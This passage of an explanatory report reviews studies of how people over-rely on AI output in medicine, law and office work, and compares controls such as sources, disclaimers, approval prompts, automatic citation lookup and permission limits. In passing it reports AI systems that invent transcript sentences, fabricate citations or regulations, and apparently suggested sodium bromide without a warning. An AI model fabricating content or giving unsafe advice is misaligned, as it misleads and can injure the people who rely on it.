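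The missed cancers led to omission errors, the kind that Skitka's training failed to reduce. They matter for anyone planting test errors in a hospital, because a test with only false alarms would have shown that the tool improved these readers' judgement. The size of the drop in detection is uncertain because the test set was small and contained far more AI errors than normal work.

### Citations and explanations

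Product designers often propose that an assistant show its sources or reasoning so that doctors can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology doctors and an assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each doctor was given 16 questions. After answering each question alone, the doctor saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own.

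The doctors' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, and only one of the 46 did worse. The sources also helped indicate whether CORA's answer was correct. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others.

When CORA was wrong and the doctor had started with the right answer, doctors who thought that none of the sources supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who saw support in at least one source kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the study did not randomly assign which doctors saw support. Doctors already persuaded by CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the support separately.

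Still, the finding suggests that checking a source is less reliable protection in medicine than in law. A lawyer who reads a cited opinion carefully can usually tell whether it supports the argument. But an assistant can accurately report a genuine medical source that is still a bad basis for a decision about a particular patient. Checking the source would then only make the error more convincing, as with the outdated retention schedule on Maria's intranet.

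The format of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses in order with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI. The other two groups were 5.0 and 2.5 points more accurate, but these differences could be due to chance.

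When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists did worst with the ranked list. They gave its wrong first choice as their own diagnosis in 63% of cases when the accompanying explanation was correct and 80% when it wasn't, compared with 25% and 31% with the plain answer. Doctors use lists of alternatives to encourage doubt, but here the list may have given the impression that GPT-4 had already considered the other possibilities.

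Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch errors. Their figures give this only weak support, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30%) as with the plain answer. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of the cases right, against 75% for the plain answer and 65% for the first diagnosis on its list. In cases where GPT-4's output was equally correct in every format, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the list group 95.8%. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The format probably helps, but better advice may account for much of the gain.

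### Assistants in live consultations

Written cases give doctors all the facts at once, whereas in a consultation they have to decide what to ask. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. They had no reference sources in either case, so the gain over ordinary practice may be smaller. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations.

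The researchers also ran the assistant in the consultations where doctors couldn't see its advice. This shows how often a doctor and the assistant independently make the same mistake, an overlap that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu thought important. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 38.8% of consultations where the suggestion was hidden and 55.8% where it was visible. On those figures, about 70% of the matching errors would have happened anyway. The difference between the two rates looks like overreliance, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Any hospital testing an assistant could copy this design, since it only requires running the system for a period without showing anyone its advice.

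A much larger trial found no sign that doctors were copying an AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to use a chatbot alone before seeing a specialist, use it with staff support, or see the specialist directly. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients used the chatbot alone, compared with 4.41 minutes without it.

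The researchers then checked whether patients' use of the chatbot had affected the doctors' notes. An automatic classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who hadn't. There was no significant difference in how the doctors recorded the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

This is good evidence that doctors in a busy clinic don't copy the chatbot's output wholesale when they still talk to the patient and can hear a different account. It is weaker evidence about wrong advice, because no errors were deliberately introduced in the trial. If the chatbot had misled doctors about one patient in a hundred, the notes as a whole would have looked almost the same. The specialists also spent only about 15 seconds on each report. Some may have resisted the chatbot's suggestions only because they didn't read them closely, although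 65% called it useful for their decisions.

### Documented incidents

There are few incidents outside experiments in which an AI output is known to have been wrong and to have injured someone. The poisoning that Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes close. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and used for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed hallucinations, and stayed for three weeks.

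The poisoning is well established, but ChatGPT's part in it rests on the patient's account, because his doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT themselves what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and gave no specific health warning. The man may have mistaken a true statement about another use of bromide, such as cleaning, for dietary advice.

There is better evidence that transcription software invents text than that the invented text injures patients. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper added whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken to about 1% of the transcripts examined. The recordings weren't medical consultations, but the Associated Press reported the same year that about 30,000 clinicians were using a note-taking tool built on Whisper, and that the tool deleted the original audio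 for data safety. Neither source establishes that an invented sentence injured a patient. Deleting the audio makes such injuries harder to identify, because a doctor who later doubts a line in the notes can't check it against the recording.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol that Sánchez cites. These are allegations and don't yet establish that AI harmed anyone.

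### Who would notice the error

In *Mata* and *Leiske*, the other side's lawyers caught the errors. Nobody in a consulting room has the job of looking for them. A second doctor may see the patient, but usually to continue the treatment, and will often start from the first doctor's notes. A negligence lawyer does look for errors, but only after an injury, and only if the patient suspects something went wrong.

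A correct diagnosis is also harder to look up than a court decision, because no database lists the diagnosis for a particular patient, and sometimes it becomes clear only later. A Swedish trial called MASAI, which Sánchez reviews, assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. But to learn whether the people reading the scans were missing other cancers, the researchers had to wait for those that came to light between screening rounds. The results were reassuring, with 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but they were published in 2026, three years after the first safety analysis. A hospital without such a trial would probably never connect a late diagnosis with one image that an AI failed to flag.

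Doctors can't detect some model failures, however carefully they work. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't work out the miss rate, because missed cases produce no alert. The hospital has to calculate it by comparing the model's output with what later happened to every patient.

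Patients may also rely on AI output directly. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both lay people and doctors deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before thinking for themselves. A doctor can form an opinion first, but people who ask a chatbot about a symptom usually do so because they don't have one, and no hospital procedure applies at home. In the bromide case, no clinician could have caught the error until the man reached the emergency department, three months after he changed his salt.

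## Controls that change how carefully people check

Any safeguard for the man in the bromide case would have had to affect how he read the answer. A warning beside the text, a link to a source, or a habit of looking things up might have helped. Employers use the same measures because they are cheap and leave the rest of the process unchanged.

Before adopting such a measure, a firm should ask how much it lowers acceptance of wrong outputs, how much it lowers acceptance of right ones, how much time it takes, and whether the effect lasts. A measure that only makes people more suspicious lowers both rates without improving their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which is measured by d′. Few experiments can show whether an effect lasts, because most end within an hour.

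### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people to cut the carbohydrates in a meal by choosing one ingredient to replace and a substitute for it. Some participants saw an AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others faced a small obstacle, such as having to give their own answer, wait, or ask for the suggestion. Psychologists call these obstacles cognitive forcing functions.

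When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion straight away picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who met an obstacle. The rate of copying both the ingredient and its replacement fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. People working without AI still did best on these meals, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for those with AI and an obstacle and 8% for those with AI alone. The obstacles therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by using the AI on these meals. They made no detectable difference to accuracy across all the meals, including those where the AI was right.

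People can also give their own answer and then abandon it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate the contents of two jars from photographs. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and answered again. On the logic questions, participants who got wrong advice that differed from their own answer switched to it 56% of the time. That figure overstates the harm, because they had answered only 36% of the questions correctly on their own and were often swapping one wrong answer for another.

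Answering first makes sense only for someone who has a basis for an answer. A doctor can form a diagnosis before looking at the AI's, but Maria doesn't know how long the law requires her firm to keep a contract. If the firm made her guess, she would probably write "seven years" from memory, and an assistant that could see the guess might agree with it. She could answer first on payment forms, by copying the account number from the supplier's record before the screen shows the number the assistant found.

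### Disclaimers and highlighted uncertainty

Bo and colleagues compared ordinary advice with three altered versions. The first added a sentence reminding people to verify the information. The second used red or pink to highlight words the model had given a low probability. The third argued for an answer without stating it, so readers had to work it out.

On the logic questions, acceptance of wrong advice fell from 56% with the ordinary version to 44% with the reminder, 38% with highlighting and 37% when the answer was left unstated. Acceptance of right advice was 66% with the ordinary version, 71% with the reminder, 52% with highlighting and 58% with the unstated answer, though any of these differences could be due to chance. Based on these figures, d′, which measures how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, rises from 0.26 to 0.70 with the reminder but only to 0.36 with highlighting.

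Highlighting would be a poor tradeoff if it really makes users reject right advice and the AI is usually right. Suppose 1,000 answers contradict what users first thought, and 20 of them are wrong. Highlighting would stop users from accepting about four wrong answers, but it would also make them reject about 137 right ones. It is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 38 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

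The apparent benefit of the one-sentence reminder may well be a fluke. It was the only clear improvement in the balance between right and wrong advice among twelve comparisons, and it did not appear on the jars. Participants also saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer. They modelled theirs on disclaimers that chatbots already display, so Maria may have had one on her screen when she copied the seven-year figure.

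A word's probability is also a poor guide to whether a statement is true. A model can split probability between two synonyms and still give a high probability to a false number. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable estimates of uncertainty are harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems. Participants who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

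Leaving the answer unstated took participants the most time. On the jar task, their time relative to their first attempt was nearly twice what it was with ordinary advice. Leaving the answer out also reduced the share who moved at all towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%, perhaps because many didn't want to do the last calculation. If a firm tried this, busy staff might stop using the assistant or ask another one.

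### Explanations and sources

Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers, even though they seem to give people something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people and a fictional assistant that was right half the time. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered it correctly. Some responses gave only an answer, while others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

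When answers had no sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. The increase for wrong answers is small enough to be due to chance, but the 82.8% figure includes some answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. Across answers with and without sources, people accepted about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation.

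An explanation helps people tell right from wrong only if explanations for wrong answers look worse. In this experiment, when answers came without sources, participants rated the quality of the justification almost the same for right answers (5.52 out of 7) and wrong ones (5.51). The researchers had told ChatGPT which answer to justify each time. A model's explanation usually gives reasons why the answer would be correct, which may have little to do with how the model arrived at it. In a smaller study that Kim and colleagues ran beforehand, several people thought ChatGPT's explanations described how it had worked.

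Explanations also seem to satisfy people's curiosity. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, the share of participants who said they would probably ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% without an explanation to 27.6% with one. A paragraph of fluent detail looks more complete than a bare "yes", and readers who don't know the subject have little besides fluency to judge it by.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People still accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, a lower rate than for those with consistent ones. The comparison is rough, because only three questions had contradictory explanations and they may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues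 suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. That might help with errors like the one about Brazil, but the other nine explanations contained no contradictions.

Sources worked better. When there was no explanation, adding links to sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. People also spent longer on the questions, particularly those the assistant got wrong, where the average time rose from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes.

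Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The sources were real and tended to be accurate, so people who opened one and still answered incorrectly may have chosen the least useful of the three or skimmed it. A link to the exact passage would probably work better than a link to a long page. Kim and colleagues also suggest placing sources above the explanation.

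Whether to include an explanation along with the sources depends partly on how often the assistant is right. People were most accurate with sources alone when the assistant was wrong (31.8%, against 23.1% with both) and with both when it was right (79.9%, against 73.4% with sources alone). On these figures, adding the explanation produces more correct answers overall if the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. A firm might still leave it out for decisions where a wrong answer does far more harm than a needless check.

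### Pay and immediate feedback

Changing people's incentives had a larger effect than most of the changes to the screen. In their third study, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people and again gave them a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. One group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. The other group got neither the bonuses nor the feedback.

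Among people who consulted the chatbot, paying them for correct answers and showing them their mistakes as they went increased how often they rejected faulty advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed correct advice more often, up from 87.6% to 92.2%, so they had become better at telling correct advice from faulty advice, not just more suspicious. On those rates, d′ increases from about 0.31 to 1.22. But they still followed more than half of the faulty advice.

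Some of the improvement probably came from participants thinking harder about the questions, whether or not they could use the chatbot. On a question where nobody could use it, accuracy was 42.4% without pay and feedback and 64.2% with them. When the chatbot was available but faulty, accuracy was 30.7% and 45.5%. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the unpaid group and about 19 in the paid group, which did better in both situations but also had more room for a drop.

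The study combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which mattered more. If pay accounted for most of the effect, an employer could offer a bonus. But a bonus alone might achieve little if people needed the feedback to know when they were making mistakes.

Few workplaces can give feedback like this, because it requires knowing the right answers in advance, as Shaw and Nave did. Maria has to ask for the retention period because her employer doesn't already know it, and the consequences of her answer might appear only years later, if at all.

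Feedback could even make people less careful when the AI is usually right. Participants in the experiment quickly saw that the chatbot often failed. If Maria got instant feedback on her 200 answers a year, she would see that the assistant was right 196 times. She would correctly learn that it is reliable on average, but that wouldn't help her recognise the four wrong answers.

Pay creates a further problem when nobody knows the right answer. If the firm paid Maria for every form that drew no complaint, it would reward her for errors nobody found and give her a reason to keep quiet about any she discovered later.

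Some jobs come closer to the experiment because people can soon find out whether an output is right. A programmer can run tests within minutes, though tests catch only the faults they cover. An accounts team can call a supplier and find out the same day whether a changed account number is real. Elsewhere, a firm can give immediate feedback on seeded errors because it already knows the answers. Seeded errors would be far less frequent than the errors in the experiment, so the effect would probably be smaller.

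### Verification training

Training in how to check AI output is easy to buy and record, but passing a quiz doesn't show that someone will catch errors at work. *Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) randomly assigned 151 people to one of two three-minute lessons. One taught them to think for themselves before consulting AI and to check important claims against independent sources. The other covered ordinary computer security, such as passwords and backups. Everyone then took the same 18-item test. The group that took the AI lesson scored 65.3%, compared with 57.4% for the other group.

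That is a respectable gain for three minutes, but participants only had to recognise good practice in written scenarios, such as choosing a suitable way to verify a message. The test didn't measure how many wrong AI outputs they accepted. The scoring rubric also used the principles from the AI lesson, which gave the group that took it an advantage. They gained most on ethical questions, where their score rose from 36% to 52%. Their gains on spotting threats and on judgement could be due to chance. Participants took the test in the same session as the lesson, so the trial can't show whether they would remember it a week later or act on it under a deadline.

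Phishing training has been tested much more rigorously. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The organisation sent them fake phishing emails over eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page, except for a randomly chosen group who saw only an error message. The four kinds of training page differed in whether they were interactive and whether they discussed the email that had fooled the employee.

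Training lowered the average click rate by only about two percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, since some fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others about 30%. A firm that tests its staff before and after a course therefore needs an untrained group that takes the same tests. Otherwise, it could easily mistake an easier second test for an improvement.

The organisation also required all employees to take a general security course every year, and Ho and colleagues found no relationship between how recently people had taken it and whether they clicked. Mirian said in KPBS's *Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn’t work* (2025) that someone who had just finished the course was as likely to click as someone who had taken it 8, 10 or 12 months earlier. Since everyone had to take the course, this could mean either that the course had no effect or that its effect lasted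 all year. A lasting effect seems unlikely, because in earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, improvements on security quizzes disappeared after one to five months.

The problem was partly that employees hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter were formally completed. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Those who completed more of the static lessons were more likely to click.

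The training also reached few people at a time, because only about 10% of employees clicked in a typical campaign and saw a training page. Yet more than half of employees clicked at least once over the eight months, so avoiding one fake email was weak evidence that an employee would avoid the next. Similarly, a firm that retrained only the staff who missed a seeded error would leave out many who would miss the next one.

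Ho and colleagues also describe a trial in another organisation where staff did no better after training than after an email warning of consequences for future failures. Much of the benefit of training may come from reminding people that the threat exists. If so, a short reminder at the right moment could replace a long course, but only for as long as people keep reading it.

None of these trials tested whether people check AI output. Spotting a suspicious email is a different skill, and AI training might work better because staff use the assistant every day. But both kinds of training ask people to notice a rare problem during routine work, and other evidence also suggests AI training may not help much. Qazi's doctors scored lower with flawed advice despite 20 hours of AI training, and the firm in *Leiske* had trained over 200 employees.

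A course can still correct a specific false belief about a tool, such as the State Farm lawyer's belief that her tool checked citations. It can also teach a procedure that people couldn't otherwise follow, such as finding a regulation in the public database. It is much less likely to get them to follow that procedure on the two-hundredth answer of the year.

### Warnings and approval requests

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequences, an effect psychologists call habituation. If Maria's AI assistant displays "Check important information" under every answer, the warning becomes a little easier to ignore each time she ignores it and nothing bad happens.

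Approval requests are worse in one respect, because people must respond before they can continue working. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention". Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%.

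Most of those commands were probably safe, so a better test is whether people refuse a dangerous one. In an experiment, the company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 prompts. Habituation may explain the difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command, so repetition can explain only a small part of the problem.

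Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly. The testers were also working on someone else's code in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Developers may take more care with their own projects. On the other hand, the dangerous command was meant to be obvious, and real ones can be much harder to recognise.

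Users also get rid of prompts altogether. According to the same article, 62% had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the most powerful kind of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. A firm that adds approval requests to make an agent safer may therefore end up with fewer checks than before.

People paid more attention to other kinds of request. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Plans come up less often than commands, describe the work in ordinary language, and affect whether users get what they want. Many of the rejections were probably about preferences rather than safety, but they show that people do read some requests. A firm could therefore ask for one decision about a readable plan instead of fifty about single steps. The plan would need to mention anything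 irreversible, and the agent would have to stop if it departed from the plan.

People should take longer to start ignoring warnings that appear only when something looks wrong, provided the warnings are usually right. HAT-Lab's alerts helped more people notice attacks, but a real detector would also raise false alarms. A detector that catches 90% of wrong answers and also flags 5% of right ones would correctly flag about four of the 200 answers Maria gets in a year and mistakenly flag about ten. She would soon learn that most alerts are false. She might still check all fourteen, since that takes just over an hour a year, but an employee who received fourteen in one morning probably wouldn't.

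### Choosing a measure and noticing when it fails

In the table, arrows run from the ordinary condition to the condition with the measure. The tasks differ too much to rank the measures by these figures alone.

| Measure | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted | Time or effort | Evidence that it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle before the AI's answer (Buçinca and colleagues) | 64% → 48% for the ingredient to replace | Overall accuracy about the same | An extra step for every answer | None; single experiment |
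| Reminder to verify (Bo and colleagues, logic questions) | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% | Very little | None; four questions per person |
| Highlighted uncertainty (same experiment) | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% | Some extra reading time | None; four questions per person |
| Unstated answer (same experiment) | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58% | The most of the three | None; four questions per person |
| Explanation without sources (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% | Up to ten seconds | None; one session |
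| Sources without explanation (same experiment) | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% | 11 to 30 seconds | None; one session |
| Pay and immediate feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 80% → 58% | 88% → 92% | Someone must know every right answer | None; one session |
| Three-minute lesson (Aydin) | Not tested; quiz score 57% → 65% | Not tested | Three minutes | None; same-session quiz |
| Phishing training (Ho and colleagues) | About two points fewer clicks | Not tested | Often under ten seconds, because people leave | Small effect over eight months |
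| Permission prompts (Anthropic) | 86% of dangerous commands approved | 97% of all prompts approved in ordinary use | Dozens or hundreds of decisions a day | Refusals lower after 50 prompts |

Sources are useful for questions that have a published answer. For Maria's retention periods, the assistant should link to the exact section of the regulation, and the firm should give her time to read it. An explanation adds little because she doesn't have the legal knowledge to judge it. For payment forms, she should copy the account number from the supplier's record before she sees the assistant's version, but emails need neither this step nor a source.

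Doctors and other experts can reasonably give their own view before seeing the AI's, particularly on cases where they are often right and the AI makes different mistakes. Requiring this is harder to justify when the AI is far more accurate than the person. A firm might then ask for a first opinion only on a sample of cases, which would also show how often people change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

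Approval requests should be rare enough that people can read each one. A request should state what will change, who will be affected and whether anyone can undo it. A manager is more likely to catch a mistake if the request says "Delete the only copy of 4,000 contracts" than if it shows only a file path and a button. Using pay and feedback to encourage careful checking suits work where people soon find out whether an output was right. Training is most useful when staff start using a tool or when the tool changes.

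Any of these measures can become a formality while the records still look good. One sign is that people finish sooner than they could have read the material. If Maria's manager approves a two-page policy in eight seconds, he hasn't checked it. Other signs are links that nobody opens, shared tips for skipping a prompt, and required first answers that are blank, identical from case to case, or always the same as the AI's. Seeded errors provide the best evidence. If staff accept them as often with the measure as without it, the measure isn't working.

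A firm can test this by introducing the measure in half of its teams and seeding errors in the AI outputs of all of them, then repeating the test some months later, once the novelty has worn off. It would need about 65 seeded errors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 80% to 58%. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8%, roughly the size of the effect in the phishing trial, would take about 3,200 in each half. Most firms could never detect an effect that small, so they have reason to doubt a supplier who claims to have measured one with a few dozen staff.

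A firm should change or remove a measure that has become a formality. Otherwise, the next reader may see a tick in the box marked "AI output verified" and assume that someone has already looked up the regulation.

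## Controls that do not depend on the user's attention

Even when Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and showed them their mistakes, participants followed 58% of the chatbot's faulty advice. A security engineer assumes a rate like that and arranges the work so that following bad advice does little harm.

A firm can check outputs automatically, limit what an accepted output can do, delay its effects or make them reversible, or add a second check that uses independent information. Each of these relies more on people's attention than the one before it, so it usually makes sense to consider them in that order.

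### Automatic checks

An automatic check compares an output with a trusted reference before anyone acts on it, so nobody has to decide whether to believe the output. It works best for questions with a single right answer that someone has already recorded, such as whether a court case exists.

Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* documents a free service of this kind for US case law. The software recognises a citation by its volume, page and reporter (the series of books that publishes the decision). It corrects known typos and looks the citation up in a database of about 18 million citations. It returns one result if the case is missing from the database and another if it doesn't recognise the reporter, such as "Umbrella" in "33 Umbrella 422". It doesn't look up statutes or law journals, so a similar tool would not have caught the regulation that Maria's assistant invented.

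Another program can search each opinion for the words a brief quotes from it. Hicks describes two mistakes that would pass both checks. A brief can rely on a real case that a later court has overturned, which takes a citator (a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision) to discover. Or it can needlessly concede a point, which only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice.

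An approved-package list applies the same idea to software. The company keeps its own copy of a public registry, limited to vetted packages, and its computers can install packages only from that copy. If a coding assistant recommends a name that an attacker registered yesterday, the installation fails whether or not the programmer suspects anything. Unless the list also fixes the version of each package, it doesn't help when an attacker takes over an approved package and publishes a malicious update. It also doesn't detect insecure code that the assistant writes itself. If approval takes a week, programmers will look for ways around it, such as pasting a package's code into their own project.

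### Limits on what an accepted output can do

Many outputs have no reference to check against, but a firm can still limit the damage they do. For example, a hospital can set an infusion pump to refuse any dose above a maximum, whoever or whatever recommended it. If the maximum is 10 mg, the pump will block 50 mg when the doctor meant 5 mg, but it will allow 8 mg for a patient who should have had 4 mg, or the wrong drug at a dose below that drug's maximum.

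*An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites reviews in which medication automation cut serious medication errors by 30% to 50%. That figure covers automation in general and doesn't isolate the effect of dose limits. But prescribers interviewed for *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* said that inflexible ordering processes could force them into mistakes. A hospital therefore needs a route for legitimate exceptions, such as a pharmacist's approval, and should count how often staff use it.

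Restricted permissions similarly limit the damage a wrong output can do, which is why the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends restricting AI systems' access to tools and data. Maria's assistant needs to read invoices and fill in forms, but it doesn't need to create supplier accounts, release payments or delete messages.

But in the Meta incident, the agent's advice caused damage through an employee's permissions, not the agent's own. If Maria can add a bank account and pay money into it by herself, restricting the assistant achieves little. The firm should give those two powers to different people.

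Anyone who sets a cap should consider how an attacker would get round it. If payments under $2,000 don't need a phone call to the supplier, a fraudster who learns this can send 30 invoices for $1,900 each and collect $57,000. A weekly cap on the total paid to all new accounts would prevent that, though it would also delay payments to some genuine suppliers in a busy week.

### Delays and reversible actions

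A delay helps only if something happens in the meantime that could reveal the error. If Maria's firm waited 90 days before shredding but nobody looked at the boxes, it would lose the same contracts three months later. The firm could use those 90 days to send each department a list of the contracts due for destruction and have a lawyer confirm the retention period.

Engineers often apply a change to a small part of a system and check for problems before extending it. Suppose an AI assistant recommends a change to the rules on who can open a million customer records. The engineers could apply the change to 1% of the records and have a test account, which should have no access, try to open them. If the account succeeds, the system automatically reverses the change, and the mistake has exposed 10,000 records instead of a million.

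Staging works only for faults that show up quickly. A retention period that is three years too short would look fine at every stage. Reversing a change also doesn't undo everything, because anyone who read those 10,000 records still knows what they contained.

Keeping copies makes deletion reversible, but storage costs money and old copies can leak. If the documents contain personal data, the firm may also be legally required to delete them. Keeping copies in a restricted archive for a fixed period is usually a better compromise than keeping everything.

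### Second checks with independent information

A second check still depends on someone's attention, although it needn't be the user's. Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. At those rates, about 1,160 double checks prevent one error. The same paper reports that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a safety organisation, ranks checklists and double checks fourth among seven strategies for reducing errors.

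Other evidence on double-checking is mixed. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier review that found three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses double-checked.

Many second checks aren't independent, which may explain why they catch so little. In a "primed" check, the second nurse knows what the first expects to find. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes nurses using primed checks to obtain the two signatures the rules required. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and saw no reason to repeat the whole process.

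That nurse was probably right nearly every time, so demanding more care may not change much. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double checks mainly in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them properly.

Software can also make priming harder. In the invoice job, the payment system could require Maria's colleague to enter the account number from the supplier's record, and block the payment if it differs from the one on the form. This fails if the record is wrong, for instance because a fraudster persuaded someone to change it.

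### A worked example with 4,000 citations

The following invented figures show how these controls combine. Lawyers at a firm use AI to draft documents containing 4,000 citations a year, of which 80 are wrong. Fifty name cases that don't exist, and 30 misdescribe real cases. The lawyers catch 20% of each kind themselves. An automatic lookup then catches 98% of the remaining nonexistent cases, and a reader who opens the cited cases catches 60% of the remaining misdescriptions.

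| Stage | Nonexistent cases left | Misdescribed cases left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| After the lawyers' own checks | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| After the lookup | 0.8 | 24 | About 25 |
| After a careful reader | 0.8 | 9.6 | About 10 |
| After a relaxed reader instead | 0.8 | 17.7 | About 19 |

The lookup removes 39 errors and costs very little. The reader removes about 14 more, but at ten minutes per citation this takes roughly 660 hours, or about 46 hours for each error caught. Few firms would pay for that, but they could have someone read only the cases an argument depends on, where a misdescription would do the most harm.

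The last row shows what could happen if the reader assumed a citation was fine because it passed the lookup. Its figure comes from *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), in which 120 senior medical students prescribed medicines in simulated cases, each containing one dangerous error. With no automatic checker, the students missed 49.1% of the errors. When a checker flagged the error, they missed 8.3%. When the checker was running but failed to flag the error, they missed 77.8%, even though the researchers had told them to verify the alerts and given them a reliable drug reference.

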